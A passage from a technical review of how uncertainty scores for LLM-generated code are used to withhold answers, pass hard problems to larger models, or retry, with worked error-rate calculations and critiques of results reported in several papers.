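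Errors should be rarer on ordinary pairs, and comparing each patch with only one representative per group would require fewer comparisons. The method also takes substantial compute. The model averaged 28 steps per difficult pair, so comparing all 45 pairs among ten patches would take about 1,270 steps at that rate. Ugare and Chandra measured how accurately the model judges pairs, but not whether agreement among an agent's patches predicts that they are correct.

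## How well do the scores decide when to withhold an answer?

Someone who receives a program along with an entropy of 0.90 still has to decide whether to use it. The simplest policy is to withhold every answer whose uncertainty is above a threshold, which is called *abstention*. A lower threshold lets fewer wrong programs through but also withholds more correct ones.

### How a threshold trades answers for errors

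Two rates describe what a threshold does. The true-positive rate, $t$, is the share of right answers that it accepts, and the false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a share $a$ of all answers is right, then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,f}{a\,t+(1-a)\,f}$$

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calls this the selection-conditioned error rate and tries to keep it below a target. Users care about this rate, and it depends heavily on how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose a threshold accepts 70% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones:

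| Right before the threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 38% | 7% |
| 20% | 18% | 22% |
| 5% | 8% | 58% |

The AUROC could be the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how many answers are right. A threshold that works well on easy requests can therefore let through more wrong programs than right ones on hard requests.

A good ranking also doesn't show where the threshold should be. Suppose a correct program saves its user one hour and an undetected mistake wastes nine. Using a program is worthwhile only if its probability of being correct is above 0.9. The user could apply that rule directly to a calibrated probability. To apply it to an entropy, someone must first use labelled examples to find the value that corresponds to 0.9, and that value may change from one set of problems to the next, as functional clustering's thresholds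 did.

### What functional clustering's bound limits

Ravuri and Amarasinghe return a program if its behaviour group's share of the samples is at least $\tau$. They support this rule with a bound that shrinks exponentially as the number of samples $n$ grows. If the group's true share is $C$, below the threshold, then the probability that its observed share $\hat C_n$ reaches the threshold anyway is limited by

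$$\Pr[\hat C_n\ge\tau]\le e^{-n\,D(\tau\|C)},\qquad D(\tau\|C)=\tau\ln\frac{\tau}{C}+(1-\tau)\ln\frac{1-\tau}{1-C}$$

For 100 samples and a true share 0.2 below the threshold, the paper gives $D$ as about 0.14 and the bound as about one in a million. But $D$ depends on the threshold as well as the size of the gap. With a threshold of $\tau=0.6$ and a true share of $C=0.4$, $D$ is 0.081 and the bound is about 3 in 10,000. A gap of 0.2 gives a $D$ of 0.14 only for thresholds near 0.32 or 0.95. The number of samples matters even more. With ten samples and the same $\tau$ and $C$, the bound is 0.44 and the exact probability is 0.17.

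A larger problem is that the bound limits only the chance of misjudging the group's share, not the chance that the group is wrong. If a model makes the same mistake in 70% of its programs, those programs form a group that passes a threshold of 0.6 about 85% of the time with ten samples and about 99% of the time with 100. More samples make this error more likely, so the bound doesn't support the claim that the error rate of returned answers falls exponentially towards zero. More samples also can't fix a false merge, because the test inputs stay the same.

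### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

To limit the error rate itself, we need problems on which we can check the answers. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, use a set of such problems, called a calibration set, to choose the threshold:

1. The model writes one program for each calibration problem, and its average token log-probability serves as the confidence score.
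2. A fuzzer runs the problem's reference solution on many inputs and records the outputs. This produces test cases without anyone writing them by hand.
3. Each program counts as correct if the tests show with 95% confidence that it would pass at least a chosen share of such tests, 65% by default.
4. For a candidate threshold, the method counts the wrong programs among those accepted and calculates an upper confidence limit for their error rate. It adds five percentage points for programs that the tests may have labelled correct by mistake.
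5. It searches for the lowest threshold that keeps this limit within the target.

The method guarantees that the error rate among answered problems is no higher than the calculated limit, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration problems, where $\delta$ is 0.1 by default. If no threshold meets the target, the method uses the threshold with the lowest limit and reports that limit instead.

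This guarantee holds for any score and any model if future requests come from the same distribution as the calibration problems and are independent of one another. It applies to the average over many requests, not to a particular program.

Guaranteeing a low error rate takes a lot of data. Even if every accepted calibration answer is right, it takes 45 of them to show with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and 230 to show that it is below 1%. The search compares several thresholds, which raises these numbers. The default settings also add five percentage points to the limit to allow for mislabelled programs, so it can never be below 5%.

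The table shows the results for GPT-4o, averaged over random splits of each benchmark into calibration and test problems.

| Benchmark | Target | Wrong, answering everything | Wrong among answered | Problems answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43% | 22% | 34% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29% | 30% | 99.6% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17% | 17% | 99.8% |

Only the APPS result is very informative, because GPT-4o already met the target on the other three benchmarks without withholding anything. The method still withheld most answers on HumanEval, probably because the benchmark has only 164 problems and a small calibration set gives wide confidence limits. On APPS, errors fell by half, but the model answered only a third of the problems, and more than a fifth of those answers were still wrong.

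Part of the loss on APPS comes from the guarantee. Without the allowance for mislabelled programs, the system answered 46% of the problems with an error rate of 28%, but it exceeded its target in some tests. The definition of correctness also matters. When Jeong and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it matched the reference solution's text, the system answered almost no problems. Using fuzzed tests made less difference on APPS with GPT-4o, where 21 of the benchmark's own tests per problem gave nearly the same result.

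A better score should allow more answers at the same error rate. Jeong and colleagues also tried a score that is half token log-probability and half the share of additional tests the program passes. With GPT-3.5 on MBPP, using this score to withhold answers cut the error rate from 49% to 15%, with 58% of the problems still answered. But the fuzzer in these experiments gets its tests from reference solutions, which a user with a new request would not have.

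### A guarantee based on behaviour groups

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, calibrate a threshold on behaviour groups instead. Their system, CodeRefuser, determines whether the model should attempt a task. It is designed to decline tasks on which $k$ random programs would probably all be wrong. That probability, H@k, is 1 minus pass@k. The experiments use $k=3$ and a tolerance of 0.2. Someone who wants just one program needs a stricter rule. In the median example, six of ten programs are correct, so H@3 is 0.03 and CodeRefuser should accept the task, even though a single random program has a 40% chance of being wrong.

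For each task, the model writes 64 programs and 64 test cases. CodeRefuser discards tests that crash many of the programs or produce widely varying outputs, because such tests often have invalid inputs. It then groups the programs by output and accepts the task if the largest group is big enough. Another version accepts the task if the entropy is low enough.

On HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 73% of the refusals by the version based on group size were justified, meaning that H@3 was above 0.2. When no tests were discarded, only 44% were justified. On MBPP, about half of the refusals for the same model were unnecessary.

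Zhou and colleagues also calibrated on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, and report no significant decline. That is roughly true for three of the four models, but for Qwen2.5-Coder the share of justified refusals fell from 73% to 41%.

The calibration counts every withheld task as having no risk and averages over all tasks, so meeting the tolerance of 0.2 doesn't mean that at most 20% of the accepted tasks fail. If CodeRefuser withholds 30% of tasks, an average risk of 0.2 allows a risk of 0.29 on the tasks it accepts. A rule that withheld 80% would meet the tolerance even if the model failed every task it attempted. CodeRefuser is still clearly more useful than perplexity, a score based on token probabilities. On MBPP with Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeRefuser withheld 30% of tasks to meet the tolerance, while perplexity had to withhold over 80%.

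### Abstention without a guarantee

Most studies choose a threshold and report the results. Sharma and David did this for GPT-3.5 on LiveCodeBench, using their scores based on symbolic execution. They counted a program as correct if it passed more than 90% of the tests, chose the threshold that classified the most answers correctly on half the data, and tested it on the other half.

| Score | Classified correctly | Wrong but accepted | Right but withheld |
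|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic groups, weighted by token probability | 81.2% | 0.01% | 17.5% |
| Symbolic groups, all samples weighted equally | 77.8% | 0.01% | 20.3% |
| Probability of the top answer | 36.5% | 26.8% | 37.3% |

The figure of 0.01% can't be right as written. LiveCodeBench had 831 problems at the time, so a single accepted mistake would be 0.12%. The paper's introduction gives the rate as 0.02%, which has the same problem. These figures may be proportions written as percentages. If 0.01 means 1% of all answers, the rows add up to nearly 100%. If there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that 1% would be 2% of the wrong ones, which would explain the 0.02 in the introduction.

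GPT-3.5 was usually wrong on this benchmark, so Sharma and David removed some of the wrong answers at random before choosing and testing the threshold. Otherwise, a rule that withheld everything would have scored well. But removing wrong answers also makes the accepted answers look more reliable than they would be in use. If half of the remaining answers were right and the corrected figures hold, the better score accepted 65% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, and about 3% of the accepted answers were wrong. With the same threshold, that error rate would have been 11% if only 20% of answers had been right, and 22% if only 10% had been right.

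Wei and colleagues measured how many correct answers a system can accept if it accepts only 5% of the wrong ones. They compared the entropy of one model's samples with ensemble entropy, which also reflects disagreement between two models. In each case, the system returned a program from the largest group.

| Model | Second model | Right answers accepted, one model | Right answers accepted, both |
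|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 39.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | 18.0% | 48.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 40.5% | 60.4% |

These gains are large, but the percentages in the last two columns refer to different sets of right answers because the second model also changes which programs the system returns.

The figures for single models may even be too high. When Wei and colleagues allowed 10% of wrong answers through instead of 5%, the share of right answers accepted almost exactly doubled for Qwen3-Coder-30B (to 36.0%) and gpt-oss-20B (to 80.8%). We would see this if no threshold fell between these points and the paper had filled the gap with a straight line. The strictest rule that accepts any answers requires all twelve programs to agree. If that rule already lets through more than 10% of the wrong answers, the only way to reach 5% is to withhold some of the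 unanimous answers at random. The two-model figures don't show this doubling, so the second model may have made strict thresholds possible.

The paper's headline result, a 53% improvement in accuracy, is harder to interpret. It comes from Qwen3-Coder-30B at the 10% setting, where filtering by the two-model score kept 77% of right answers and withheld at least 90% of wrong ones. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of those two rates, so it must be at least 77%, but the paper reports 63%. The reported accuracy and these rates must therefore come from different thresholds.

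A threshold usually looks too good when it is tested on the same problems used to choose it. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* avoids this by choosing its threshold on one part of the data and testing it on another, as Sharma and David do.

### Passing uncertain problems to a larger model

Instead of withholding an uncertain answer, a system can give the problem to a stronger model. Wei and colleagues call their version Cas. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B write five programs each and may revise them using the problem's public tests. Cas keeps the programs that pass, groups them by behaviour and calculates

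$$S=0.5\,\lambda-0.5\,\hat u$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the ten programs that pass the public tests and $\hat u$ is the ensemble entropy divided by its maximum for the number of groups. If $S$ is at least 0.3, Cas returns a program from the largest group. Otherwise, a larger model writes 15 programs of its own.

If all ten programs pass but one behaves differently from the other nine, $\hat u$ is 0.47 and $S$ is 0.27, just below the threshold. With equally weighted samples, Cas therefore accepts an answer only if at least six programs pass the public tests and all of those behave alike. In practice, its decisions are close to this rule. The next table applies the same reasoning to other thresholds, with Qwen3-Coder-485B as the larger model. Compute is the average number of arithmetic operations, in units of $10^{18}$.

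| Threshold | What it requires | Accepted early | Right among these | Right overall | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All ten pass and agree | 55% | 94.7% | 86.7% | 3.25 |
| 0.4 | At least eight pass, and they agree | 62% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 2.92 |
| 0.3 | At least six pass, and they agree | 70% | 92.1% | 86.1% | 2.47 |
| 0.2 | At least four pass and agree, or nearly all pass and agree | 81% | 81.8% | 79.2% | 1.90 |

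Even when all ten programs from two models passed the public tests and agreed, about one answer in 20 was wrong. The table also shows why the average accuracy of accepted answers is a poor guide for setting the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 means another 11% of the problems are accepted early, and the average accuracy of early answers falls by ten points. But only about 18% of the added answers were right, whereas the larger model solved about 79% of the same problems.

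At a threshold of 0.3, Cas used 65% less compute than running S*, the method that separates rival programs with new inputs, on the larger model alone. It solved 86.1% of the problems, compared with 87.7% for S*. When Wei and colleagues removed the public tests from the score and relied on agreement alone, only 74% of early answers were right. If just two programs pass the public tests, they may well agree by chance, which makes $\hat u$ zero. When the score used the tests without the uncertainty, 68% of early answers were right. With Qwen3-Coder-30B alone in the first stage, 87% were right.

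The saving depends on having public tests, which contest problems provide and most everyday requests do not.

### Asking the model to try again

If no larger model is available, a system can have the same model try again when its first answer looks uncertain. Rakasi and colleagues tested this with three small models. They first compared five measures of uncertainty on HumanEval. The table gives each measure's correlation with whether the answer was right.

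| Measure | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Stated confidence | −0.33 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Token entropy over several rewordings of the request | −0.63 | −0.48 | 0.02 |
| Internal-state probe | −0.20 | −0.48 | −0.42 |
| Share of samples that pass the tests | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The last measure has the strongest correlation for two of the three models, but it uses the benchmark's own tests, and someone who had those tests could run them on the answer instead.

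The probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Rakasi and colleagues trained it to predict whether the entropy over behaviour groups would be high or low, using groups formed by symbolic execution. Once trained, it needs only one answer and doesn't run any code. One version uses the hidden state near the end of the finished program, and another uses the one just before the model starts writing. On test problems, the probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.89. But even a probe that predicted entropy perfectly would miss a mistake the model always repeats.

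Rakasi and colleagues then used the probes to decide when the model should try again. If the probe's score for the finished program was too high, the model wrote up to five attempts, stopping when the score was low enough. Under a comparison policy, the model kept trying until a program passed the benchmark's tests, also with up to five attempts. The table shows the change in the number of problems solved, calculated from the reported percentages.

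| Model | Benchmark | Try again when uncertain | Try again until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HumanEval (31 problems) | −3 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | HumanEval (31 problems) | −1 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | HumanEval (31 problems) | −1 | +8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | BigCodeBench (155 problems) | −5 | +15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | BigCodeBench (155 problems) | −6 | +12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | BigCodeBench (155 problems) | +9 | +31 |

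Retrying uncertain answers made the results worse in five of six cases and took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long as giving a single answer. The HumanEval results changed by only one to three problems, which could easily be chance, but the BigCodeBench results also got worse for two of the three models.

These losses make sense because replacing an answer helps only if the new one is more likely to be right, and the same model will often fail a hard problem again. The replacements also came from random sampling, which tends to be less accurate on a single attempt than the greedy decoding that produced the first answer. Withholding an answer doesn't risk replacing a right program with a wrong one.

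The system also used the probe that reads the model's state before writing begins. When the probe signalled uncertainty, the model switched to a slower way of choosing tokens. This took up to ten times as long as ordinary decoding, and in four of six cases the model solved fewer problems.

Retrying until the tests passed helped every time, but this is close to measuring pass@5 with an oracle. Rakasi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using uncertainty scores that take little compute to decide when a check that takes more is worthwhile.

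### What the scores cost

The methods differ greatly in how much work they need for each request. The table gives typical settings from the experiments.

| Method | Programs written | Other calls to a model | Program runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token scores | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Symbolic groups (Sharma and David) | 5 | 0 | 10 symbolic comparisons |
| SDE and DSDE | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Incoherence | 10 | 0 | about 2,000 |
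| Judge model | 11 | 10 to 55 | 0 |
| Ensemble entropy (Wei and colleagues) | 12, from two models | to write test inputs | 12 per input |
| CodeRefuser (Zhou and colleagues) | 64 | to write 64 tests | up to 4,096 |
| Functional clustering (Ravuri and Amarasinghe) | 100 | to write test inputs | 100 per input |

In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, SDE, DSDE and incoherence took 6 to 27 seconds per problem. That may be acceptable for a function that someone will use for years, but it is too slow for a tool that suggests code while a person types.

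Withholding answers increases the number of programs a system generates for each answer it returns, because it also generates programs for the problems it doesn't answer. At its strictest setting on LiveCodeBench, functional clustering used 100 programs per problem and answered 15.6% of the problems, or about 640 programs for every answer returned. At the 2% setting, it used about 270 programs for every right answer. A single sample was right 35% of the time, so without an uncertainty score the models wrote about three programs for every right one, but the user couldn't tell which one was right.
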